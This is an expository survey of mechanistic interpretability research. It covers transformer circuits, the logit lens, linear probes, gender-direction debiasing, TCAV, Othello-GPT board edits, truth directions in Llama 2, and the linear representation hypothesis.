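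The team also considered counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. This and similar measures gave consistent results but did not settle how to define a copying head. Heads that carry gender or tense between words also seem to copy something, though not individual tokens. There is good evidence that copying is common in these small models, but weaker evidence on whether any particular head counts as a copying head.

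### Heads that read other heads

With two layers, a head in the second can read what a head in the first wrote. Elhage and colleagues measured how much by multiplying the matrices of the two heads and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. For the keys, the measure is

‖W_Q^T W_K W_OV‖ / (‖W_Q^T W_K‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_OV belongs to the earlier head and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. Rotations leave this ratio alone, whereas a stretch of the stream's coordinates would change it.

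Using this measure, they found what they called induction heads. A first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token and copies information about it forward. A second-layer head then attends to a position whose previous token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text, the second-layer head raises the probability of "Potter" after the next "Harry". The heads still worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where the ordinary statistics of language don't help.

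A bug in the team's software affected part of this result. The software computed the wrong product, one that responded strongly to induction heads and filtered out other connections. The corrected diagram showed more interaction between heads than the paper had described, and two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction left the main mechanism intact but contradicted the claim that the model had only one kind of connection between heads.

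Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found similar structure in two trained language models. Layers in these models write features into low-rank subspaces of the stream, each spanned by a few directions, and later layers read those features.

### Reading the stream itself

The year before, a LessWrong user called nostalgebraist had described a different method, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the final unembedding to the stream vector at an intermediate layer, as if the model had stopped there. In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers and a 1,600-dimensional stream, the resulting guesses often began as nonsense or as words of the right type, and were close to the final prediction long before the last layer. After "an aut", one early guess was "oreceptor", and the model later predicted the correct "oregressive".

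The logit lens doesn't depend on the stream's native axes either. It takes the stream's dot product with about 50,000 directions, one per token, and rotating the whole model leaves these dot products unchanged. But it needs every layer to use the same coordinates. Nostalgebraist observed that the lens would fail on a model that computed the same thing but rotated its vectors afresh at each layer, and attributed the shared coordinates to the residual connections.

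The lens reads the running total at some depth. Elhage and colleagues concluded that this total isn't the fundamental object, since it is a sum of contributions from many heads and neurons, and they preferred to trace each contribution to the logits through the weights. The lens can also miss information in the total because it shows only predictions of the next token. In one test, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". The model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the lens showed it only in the last layers, although the model must have carried some usable record of the word all along. Nostalgebraist therefore presented the lens as a view of some of what goes on in the model.

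### The stream as a bottleneck

Another reason Elhage and colleagues avoided the stream is that so much has to pass through it. They call a vector a bottleneck activation if it is smaller than the vectors before and after it. In a 50-layer model whose plain MLP layers each have four neurons per stream dimension, 25 × 4 = 100 neurons per stream dimension have written to the stream by layer 25, and about as many will read from it afterwards. With a 768-dimensional stream, that means 76,800 neurons on each side. In a gated model with the proportions that Shazeer used, the ratio would be about 67 to 1.

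There are too many neurons for each to write to its own dimension of the residual stream. The paper predicted that bottleneck activations would be unusually hard to interpret and said the neurons must somehow be communicating in superposition. It also reported signs that models manage the limited space. The token embeddings and the unembedding mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest for the layers. Some neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read, which may erase information that later layers no longer need, though the paper noted that these neurons might do so only under certain conditions.

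If the residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions, no set of perpendicular axes can give each feature its own axis. The rotation symmetry alone doesn't rule out that some rotated set of perpendicular axes would make the stream readable.

### What the paper could not explain

The method worked because an attention-only model is linear once its attention weights are fixed. MLP layers are not linear, and they hold two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. If the stream has width d, the four attention matrices in a layer together have about 4d² weights, and the two MLP matrices have 8d². Elhage and colleagues thought they could understand less than the remaining third of the parameters, since many heads interact with MLP layers.

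Elhage and colleagues could extend path expansion up to the nonlinearity. In a one-layer model with an MLP layer, the matrix W_I W_E shows how each token directly excites or inhibits each neuron, and W_I W_OV W_E shows the same for tokens that reach the neuron through a head. After the nonlinearity, W_U W_O gives each neuron's effect on the logits. But describing a neuron's inputs and outputs is useful only if the neuron itself represents something. They therefore expected to need individually interpretable neurons, as in the earlier work on image classifiers.

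The team struggled to form hypotheses about what most MLP neurons did. The exception was neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. MLP neurons had seemed promising to interpret because their activations have a privileged basis, they outnumber the stream's dimensions, and information can bypass them through the stream.

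In June 2022, Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* extended the comparison with a compiled program by treating the network's architecture as the machine that runs the program. In this comparison, a researcher who can't find interpretable axes is like an engineer who can't tell which part of memory holds which variable.

In February 2023, Olah added a note to the 2021 paper on what researchers had learned since. He described the lack of progress on MLP layers as the paper's biggest weakness. The team had suspected that superposition was the cause. Olah reported that Black and colleagues had found strong evidence that typical neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, and that his team was relieved not to be alone in finding this. Exceptions included a neuron that Miller and Neo had linked to the word "an", and some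 seemingly interpretable neurons in a model that Anthropic had designed to have less superposition. Researchers had also demonstrated superposition in toy models, and Sharkey and colleagues had published an interim report on extracting features from superposition. Olah also listed rival proposals, such as the polytope lens by Black and colleagues. The attention results had fared better, and several groups had reproduced the findings on induction heads.

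### Weights and paths more than directions

Elhage and colleagues (2021) explained models in terms of tokens, attention patterns, heads and the paths between them, rather than the residual stream's coordinates or a catalogue of directions. Directions appear mainly as the subspaces that heads read from and write to, and as the eigenvectors in the copying test. An eigenvector that separates plural words from singular ones is close to a direction for grammatical number, but the team used the eigenvalues as a summary and left the eigenvectors mostly unexamined. They still hoped to understand MLP layers by interpreting individual neurons.

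The paper contributed to the move towards directions mainly by what it ruled out, and it offered no procedure for finding the direction that represents a given property. Other researchers already did this by training a simple classifier, or probe, on a model's internal vectors. They had used probes to look for linguistic properties at different depths of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Elhage and colleagues knew this work but set it aside because they wanted to explain mechanisms starting from the weights.

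## Concept directions found with labelled examples before 2021

Researchers had been reading concepts from directions for at least eight years when Elhage and colleagues set probing aside in 2021. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, trace the practice to word embeddings, tables that give each word one fixed vector. The methods use different arithmetic, but in all of them a researcher chooses a concept and collects examples of it.

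### Word analogies

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained recurrent networks, an older kind of language model than the transformer, on 320 million words of broadcast news. These networks learn a vector for each word while learning to predict text, without being given any information about grammar or meaning. Mikolov and colleagues noticed that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector. For example, the vector for "apple" minus the vector for "apples" is close to "car" minus "cars".

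They used this to answer questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?". With every word vector scaled to length 1, they computed

y = x_b − x_a + x_c

and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to y, which is the dot product of the two vectors once both have length 1. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector very close to "queen". In a later system, described in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" lands closer to "Paris" than to any other word.

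Mikolov and colleagues tested the method, which does not depend on the native axes, on 8,000 questions about word forms, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?". With their best vectors, which had 1,600 numbers each, it got 39.6% of the questions right, with accuracy ranging from 24% for adjectives to 62% for verbs. Guessing would get a small fraction of a percent right, and the best vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older technique, got 16.5%.

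The famous examples make the method look better than it is, partly because of how people usually score it. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the best answer to a formula such as king − man + woman is often the starting word itself, here "king", so the usual procedure excludes that word. The winner is then often a word very similar to it. If "man" and "woman" lie close together, subtracting one and adding the other barely moves "king", and "queen" may win because it was already a near neighbour. A correct analogy is therefore weaker evidence for a gender direction than it seems.

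### Computing a gender direction and removing it

Bolukbasi and colleagues went on to look for the direction itself. They worked with a public embedding trained on Google News articles, which has 300 numbers per word. Subtracting "he" from "she" already gives a usable direction, but any one pair brings its own noise. "Man", for instance, is also an exclamation and a verb. They therefore combined ten pairs, including she/he, woman/man, Mary/John and daughter/son, in three steps:

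1. For each pair, compute the mean of the two vectors and subtract it from both, which leaves only what differs within the pair.
2. Find the direction along which these remainders vary most, known as their first principal component.
3. Scale it to length 1 and call it g.

The first component explained most of the variation among the ten pairs. If the pairs had nothing in common, the variation would have spread fairly evenly over several components. The team also tested each pair on words that crowd workers had listed as male or female by definition. Sorting those words by whether they were closer to "she" or to "he" matched the crowd workers' labels for 92% of them, compared with 75% for "Mary" and "John".

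The dot product of a word's vector with g measures how strongly the embedding associates the word with one gender. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were among the occupations nearest to "she", and maestro, skipper and philosopher were among those nearest to "he". The occupations' positions on the she/he axis had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is.

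To remove the association from a word w, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted its component along g and restored the length:

w_new = (w − (w·g) g) / ‖w − (w·g) g‖

The researchers removed the gender component only from words that are not gendered by definition, such as "nurse" but not "queen". They then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally far from both. To test the result, they used the embedding to generate 150 analogies to she/he. A majority of crowd workers rated 19% of the analogies as stereotyped before the change and 6% after it. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the altered one completed it with "physician". Scores on standard tests of the embedding's quality hardly changed.

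### Why the bias survived

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of the gender information remained after the gender direction was removed. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender association in the original embedding, half male and half female, and used k-means to sort their altered vectors into two clusters, without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender association 92.5% of the time, against 99.9% before the removal. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

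An invented example with three numbers per word, where the gender direction is the first axis, shows how this can happen. Let "nurse" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), "receptionist" (0.6, 0.768, 0.224) and "captain" (−0.6, 0, 0.8). Removing the first coordinate and rescaling gives these cosine similarities:

| Pair | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| nurse, receptionist | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| nurse, captain | −0.36 | 0 |
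| receptionist, captain | −0.18 | 0.28 |

After the gender component is removed from every word, "nurse" and "receptionist" are still as close as before, and "captain" is still far from "nurse". A program that learns to treat "receptionist" in some way will therefore tend to treat "nurse" the same way. Gonen and Goldberg thought discrimination was more likely to arise this way, for example when a CV-screening system picks up on such cues.

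Gonen and Goldberg's clustering result shows that some of the remaining gender information lies along a direction, which their classifier's accuracy can't show because the classifier was non-linear. K-means assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so it divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the line between them. The direction of that line therefore separates 92.5% of the words by gender association, even after g has been removed. This separation may partly reflect subject matter that correlates with gender, and Gonen and Goldberg looked at the most strongly associated words, where the effect should be easiest to find. But the result does show that g doesn't hold everything the embedding has learned about gender. In their terms, g measures a word's gender association but doesn't determine it.

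They ran the same tests on an embedding by Zhao and colleagues (2018), who had added terms to the training objective that pushed gender information into the last coordinate of every vector, so that users could drop it. This gave gender its own axis during training, so there was no need to look for a gender direction afterward. The clusters in the remaining coordinates still matched gender 85.6% of the time, and the classifier reached 96.5% accuracy. Giving a concept its own axis evidently doesn't stop a network from storing much the same information elsewhere.

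### Linear probes

Later language models compute a fresh vector for each word in each text, as the residual stream does, so "bank" has one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". To find a concept in such vectors, researchers usually train a classifier on them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name "probe" for this and compared it to a thermometer that one can insert at any layer. If h is the vector of activations at some layer, the probe computes

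softmax(W h + b)

where the matrix W and the vector b are the probe's own weights, fitted to labelled examples while the network stays frozen. Each row of W belongs to one class, and the probe takes the dot product of h with it. A probe for a yes-or-no concept needs only one such vector, and its direction is the probe's estimate of where the concept lies. The fitting problem is convex, meaning that training can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

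Alain and Bengio trained linear probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier that, like a transformer, adds each block's output to a running total, to predict the network's 1,000 image classes. The error was 99% at the raw pixels, 94% after the first block, 57% after the twelfth and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every step. A linear readout can use more of the information about the image at later layers, even though those layers can't contain more of it than earlier ones, because they compute everything from what the earlier ones pass on.

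In another of their experiments, they put probes in an untrained small network for recognising handwritten digits. The probe error dropped from 8% at the input to 2% after a few layers of random weights. A low probe error can therefore come from the network's architecture and the probe's own training, even when the network has learned nothing.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to check whether a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. For example, a researcher might train a probe to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "table" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 31, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe can do this only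 by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. With invented numbers, a probe that gets 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 97% is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors encode part of speech.

They found that popular probes on ELMo were not selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at predicting parts of speech than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were substantially more selective. Which layer seems to represent parts of speech better therefore depends on whether we subtract accuracy on the control task. The same doubt applies to plots of probe accuracy against depth, like the one for ResNet-50.

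### Finding parse trees in BERT

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, examined whether the vectors of ELMo and BERT also represent the grammatical structure that connects all the words in a sentence, in addition to labels on single words such as parts of speech. This structure can be drawn as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is one step from "was" in the tree and "store" is four steps away, although "store" is right next to "was" in the sentence.

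The structural probe is a matrix B that maps each word vector h to a shorter vector. Hewitt and Manning wanted squared distances after this mapping to equal the number of steps in the tree:

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ d(w_i, w_j)

The matrix B is trained to minimize the total difference between predicted and actual parse-tree distances between words, over a collection of hand-parsed sentences. With a second matrix in place of B, the squared length ‖Bh_i‖² predicts the depth of word i in the tree.

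Squared distance can exactly match the number of steps between two words in a tree. If the root is at the origin and every step adds a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, then two words four steps apart differ by four perpendicular unit vectors. By Pythagoras' theorem, their squared distance is 4, while their ordinary distance is 2. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's post about the work, reports that the squared version also trained considerably better.

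Hewitt and Manning found matrices that recovered parse trees for both ELMo and BERT, but found none for their baselines. One baseline was ELMo's lowest layer, which gives each word a vector that ignores the rest of the sentence. The same kind of probe, trained on the same sentences, could not parse using those vectors, which partly answers the objection that the probe learns the task by itself. The recovered trees had errors. In one set of examples, the probe attached "the" to a verb, which no proper parser would do, though it kept the subject and verb close together even when several plural nouns came between them.

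Syntax here is a property of a whole subspace. Rotating the output of B leaves every distance unchanged, so the rows of B are no more special than other directions in the subspace they span. The probe also doesn't depend on the model's native axes. Hewitt notes in his post that a study of this kind can't establish that a model has learned syntax, only that it encodes syntax in a form this probe can extract.

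### Does the network use the direction?

A network may carry information that has no effect on its output, just as a photograph may show the weather on the day without anybody having wanted to record it. By 2017 a group at Google had a test that bears on this for image classifiers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, called it TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher takes these steps:

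1. **Collect examples.** Gather pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The network need never have had "striped" as a label, and in one case 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
2. **Train a classifier.** Run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets.
3. **Take the normal vector.** The classifier's boundary is flat. The unit vector v perpendicular to it, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
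4. **Measure the sensitivity.** For a zebra picture with activations a, compute how fast the zebra logit h changes as a moves a little way along v, which is the directional derivative S = ∇h(a) · v.
5. **Compute the score.** Repeat this for all the zebra pictures. The TCAV score is the fraction of them for which S is positive.
6. **Compare with chance.** Any two sets of pictures yield some vector, even if both are random. So repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time, and keep the concept only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

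Suppose the gradient of the zebra logit at some picture is (2, 1) and the stripe direction v is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and the picture counts towards the score because S is positive. A picture with S = 0.001 would count equally, since the score uses only the sign of S. A score of 0.9 therefore means that a small step along v raises the zebra logit for 90% of zebra pictures, but it doesn't measure the size of the increase.

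On two widely used classifiers, Kim and colleagues confirmed that stripes matter for zebras and red for fire engines, and found that a "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron". The last step proved its worth too. In one layer of the network the "dotted" concept got a high score for zebras, and the significance test threw it out. One of the two networks was GoogLeNet, better known in interpretability research as InceptionV1, the same network in which Olah and colleagues later studied single neurons. Neurons in such a network do have privileged axes. Kim and colleagues nonetheless treated the neurons only as the coordinates in which activations happen to come, and looked for human concepts along other directions. (Other researchers were comparing single units with random directions in vision networks at the time, which bears on whether the axes are worth looking at.)

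To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim et al. trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. In some training sets the caption was always right, and in others it was often a random word. They estimated how much each network relied on the picture by testing it on images with no caption, and the TCAV scores closely followed these estimates. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction, identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

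TCAV's weak point is the choice of examples. With the invented texts from the first section, for instance, the French examples might all be formal, like (−1, 7), and the comparison texts all casual English, like (4, −3). A classifier with its boundary midway between them has the normal vector (−0.45, 0.89), which contains twice as much formality as French. The very formal English text scores 8.9 on this vector and the neutral French one only 2.2, so a researcher who called it "French" would be measuring mostly formality. Drawing new random sets doesn't fix this, because the concept examples stay the same in all 500 runs. Kim and colleagues' paper shows a similar effect. When they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the people in the CEO pictures wore suits.

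A derivative also describes only very small changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, first released in 2020, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues made a larger change by deleting information about a property from BERT's vectors. They trained a linear probe for the property and removed the probe's directions with the same kind of projection that Bolukbasi and colleagues had applied to g. Since removing one set of directions usually leaves others that also predict the property, as Gonen and Goldberg had found, they trained a new probe on what remained, removed its directions, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting missing words, using the removal of an equal number of random directions as a control.

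How much the removal of a property hurt BERT's predictions did not correlate with how accurately a probe could read that property, and the team concluded that probing results alone can't support claims about what a model uses. The method's difficulty is the reverse of TCAV's. Deleting every direction that predicts, say, parts of speech also deletes whatever else those directions carry, so a large drop in performance might come from losing that other information. A small drop is easier to interpret, although later layers could still use a non-linear trace of the property that survives the removal.

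### What the 2021 framework took from this work

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) cited research on word embeddings as a precedent for studying a space without special axes. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) listed Mikolov's word analogies first among its empirical reasons for thinking that networks represent features as directions, and cited a critique of that result. The idea that a dot product reads out a concept was therefore already familiar when Elhage and colleagues applied it to the residual stream.

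The earlier methods all require someone to name a concept first and supply word pairs, labels, parsed sentences or pictures. That suits a researcher who wants to know whether a hiring tool encodes gender, but it is a serious limitation for one who wants to reverse engineer a network. Even a thousand successful probes would leave open what else the layer contains, and the network may not use the researcher's concepts. Kim and colleagues found a mild case of this mismatch in a model that grades eye disease from 0 to 4. The model gave weight to one type of aneurysm when assigning grade 1, although doctors associate that sign with a higher grade, and it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. They could find this only because they had thought to test for aneurysms.

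Kim and colleagues left the automatic discovery of concepts to future work. Dictionaries of directions learned without labels came later.

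## Tests of concept directions inside transformers since 2021

Amnesic probing tested whether BERT used a property by deleting every direction that carried it. Later researchers mostly changed how much of one concept's direction the residual stream contained, let the remaining layers run as usual, and checked whether the output changed as expected for that concept.

The simplest change is addition, which researchers call steering. At a chosen layer they replace the stream vector x with

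x′ = x + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the strength. To remove a concept they project it out, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with gender.

Adding a direction and projecting one out do not depend on the native axes. In the invented example, French has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding 5 times this direction to the casual English text, (4, −3), gives (7, 1), which is French to degree 5 and as casual as before. Projecting French out of the formal French text, (−1, 7), gives (−4, 3), which is still formal to degree 5 but no longer French.

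### Board positions in a model of Othello

Board games make good tests because the rules determine how the output should change after an edit. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on transcripts of Othello, in which players capture discs by enclosing them between two of their own. The model had 8 layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The training data contained only sequences of moves, not the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random legal games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The error rate was still only 0.02% for a version trained without games that started with one of the four possible opening moves, so memorised games can't explain the result.

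Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while small non-linear probes reached an error rate of 1.7%. The team concluded that the model's representation of the board was fundamentally non-linear.

Li et al. tested whether Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board to predict moves. They picked a square and adjusted the residual stream by gradient descent until a non-linear probe predicted a different disc there, repeating this at each layer from the fourth onwards. For an altered board with N legal moves, they compared those moves with the model's top N predictions and counted the wrong and missing ones. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach.

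Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had failed because of the labels. They relabelled each square by whether its disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine"), to the opponent ("yours") or to nobody. With these labels, the best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% that the non-linear probe reached with colour labels.

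The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Suppose the stream stores m along one direction (+1 for mine, −1 for yours) and t along another (+1 if Black is about to move, −1 if White is). A disc is black when (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Each colour occupies opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates black from white. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by computing m·t. A failed linear probe therefore shows only that the chosen property has no direction, and a closely related property may have one.

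Nanda and colleagues then edited the model's representation of the board by adding a multiple of the probe's vector to the stream at every layer. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit, and emptying a square left 0.02. This method matched the results of Li and colleagues' edits by gradient descent.

Researchers could also trace part of the board representation to the weights, because the residual stream is a sum of the vectors that each layer writes to it. When a move appears in the game transcript, first-layer attention heads write a vector whose cosine similarity with the "empty" direction for that square is −0.86 on average. But the board representation doesn't fully explain the model's play. Late in a game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, which suggests that the model also has a simpler way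 to find them.

The Othello edits are strong evidence because each one has to produce a particular set of legal moves, which is unlikely to happen by accident. It is less clear how far this applies to language models, because there are no fixed rules for what editing one of their concepts should produce.

### Truth and falsehood in Llama 2

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true from false statements in Meta's Llama 2 models, using simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". They first looked for where in the text the model might hold this information. They saved the stream vectors from a prompt that ended with a true statement about Toronto, then inserted them one at a time into a run on the same prompt with "Toronto" changed to "Chicago", which made the statement false. Inserting vectors from the end of the statement,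 in the middle layers, had a large effect on whether the model answered TRUE or FALSE.

They then computed a direction at those positions by subtracting the mean vector of the false statements from the mean vector of the true ones. This is cruder than training a probe, but it can give a better vector to add. Suppose truth lies along (1, 0) and some other property, say topic, lies along (0.6, 0.8). True statements have vectors (1, 0) + s(0.6, 0.8) and false ones (−1, 0) + s(0.6, 0.8), where s varies widely in both groups. The best separating direction is (0.8, −0.6), because it is perpendicular to topic and so ignores s. But

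(0.8, −0.6) = 1.25 (1, 0) − 0.75 (0.6, 0.8)

so adding it to the stream changes the topic as well as the truth value. The two means differ by (2, 0), which is truth alone, provided that the topics are balanced between the groups.

Marks and Tegmark tested directions on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, a different subject from the cities. Their score is 0 if adding the direction to false statements has no effect and 1 if it makes the model label them TRUE as confidently as it labels true statements. They also ran the reverse test, subtracting the direction from true statements.

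| Text that supplied the direction | Method | 13B model, false to true | 13B model, true to false | 70B model, false to true | 70B model, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable and improbable non-factual text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

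The two methods classified the Spanish statements with about the same accuracy, but adding their directions had very different effects on the smaller model. So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how adding its direction will affect a model.

The last row casts doubt on the claim that the first two found truth. Its direction came from text that was neither true nor false and ended in either the model's most probable token or its 100th most probable. Marks and Tegmark suspected it worked because true translations are also far more probable than false ones. But their truth directions must capture more than probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false, and probes trained on the probable and improbable text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind. Marks and Tegmark also accept that they can't distinguish truth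 from "commonly believed".

### Steering against prompting

A direction can affect a model's output and still be a poor way to control it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with the usual alternatives on Google's 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each task. For each concept, it used 72 responses that expressed the concept, written by another language model, and 72 ordinary responses from Gemma. Most steering methods derived a single vector from these examples. The exception was sparse autoencoders, which learn large dictionaries of directions without labels.

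A language model scored each steered response 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so marks of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, and a zero on any of them gave 0. This penalizes too large an α, which will force almost any concept into a text but make it unreadable. Wu and colleagues chose the strength α on half of the instructions and tested on the other half.

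Prompting, or telling the model what to write, beat every other method, and finetuning came second. Only one steering method came close, a new one that trains a single vector both to detect a concept and to induce it. Difference in means was among the best methods at detecting concepts, while sparse autoencoders were uncompetitive at both detecting and inducing them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute this conclusion about sparse autoencoders in *Steering LLMs?*, where they got close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a lightweight form of finetuning, by using a supervised procedure to choose and label the autoencoder's directions.

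AxBench measures how useful directions are, not whether concepts have them. A prompt can influence the model at every layer through its normal computation, while steering adds the same vector to every token regardless of context. I would therefore expect prompting to outperform steering even if every concept had a perfectly clean direction.

### A formal version of the hypothesis

In the truth example, the best vector for reading a concept was not the best one to add to change it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) developed a general theory of this difference in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The hypothesis is that models represent high-level concepts as directions. Park and colleagues noted that people use it to mean that word pairs differ by a common vector, that a linear probe can read the concept, or that adding a vector can change it.

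"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" (Park et al., 2023) analyzes the last step of a language model, where a context x has a vector λ(x), each word y has an unembedding vector γ(y), and the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). The paper defines a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same, such as gender in "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely of each other. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be changed into both French and Russian.

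Gender has a linear representation among the words if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all similar differences are positive multiples of one vector, γ_W. It follows that γ_W works as a probe:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = a (λ · γ_W), with a > 0

A steering vector for gender, λ_W, must raise these odds and leave every separable concept unchanged. So λ_W · γ_W must be positive, and λ_W · γ_Z zero for any separable concept Z, such as language.

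An invented vocabulary of four words in two dimensions shows how the two vectors can differ:

| Word | Unembedding vector | Change in logit after adding (1, 0) to the context | Change in logit after adding (1, −1) | Same word in new coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| queen | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| roi | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | (0, 2) |
| reine | (3, 1) | 3 | 2 | (2, 2) |

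The gender direction among the words is (1, 0), since both pairs differ by (2, 0). Adding it to the context makes "queen" more likely than "king", but also makes "roi" more likely than "king", so the text drifts towards French. Adding (1, −1) changes only gender.

The last column comes from multiplying every word vector by a matrix A, with rows (1, −1) and (0, 2). If we also multiply every context vector by the inverse transpose of A, all the dot products and probabilities stay the same. But the cosine similarity between the gender and language directions is 0.71 in the old coordinates and 0 in the new ones. Training compares only the probabilities with the data, so Park and colleagues concluded that it doesn't determine which similarity is right.

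Their solution is to choose an inner product, a rule for computing similarity, under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They call it a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that learning one concept's value for a randomly chosen word tells us almost nothing about a separable concept's value. This leads to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. For the four invented words, Cov(γ)⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying the gender difference (2, 0) by it gives (2, −2), which is the steering direction that leaves language alone. In the new coordinates, the reading and steering vectors for each concept point the same way, and ordinary dot products give the causal inner product. The choice isn't unique, however. The theory leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them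 all to 1 without a principled reason.

In a transformer with normalisation, only rotations of the representations leave the whole model's predictions exactly the same, and rotations preserve cosines. Park and colleagues' argument treats only the last step, but some ambiguity is real even there. Many models multiply each coordinate by a learned gain just before the unembedding, and we can count the gains as part of the normalisation or fold them into the word vectors. The model is the same either way, but the cosines between words differ. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) accordingly treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

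Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The team left each pair out when computing the direction it was compared with. The direction computed from French–Spanish word pairs also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the gender direction didn't. When the team steered the context "Long live the" along the gender direction, "queen" replaced "king" as the most probable next word, and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five.

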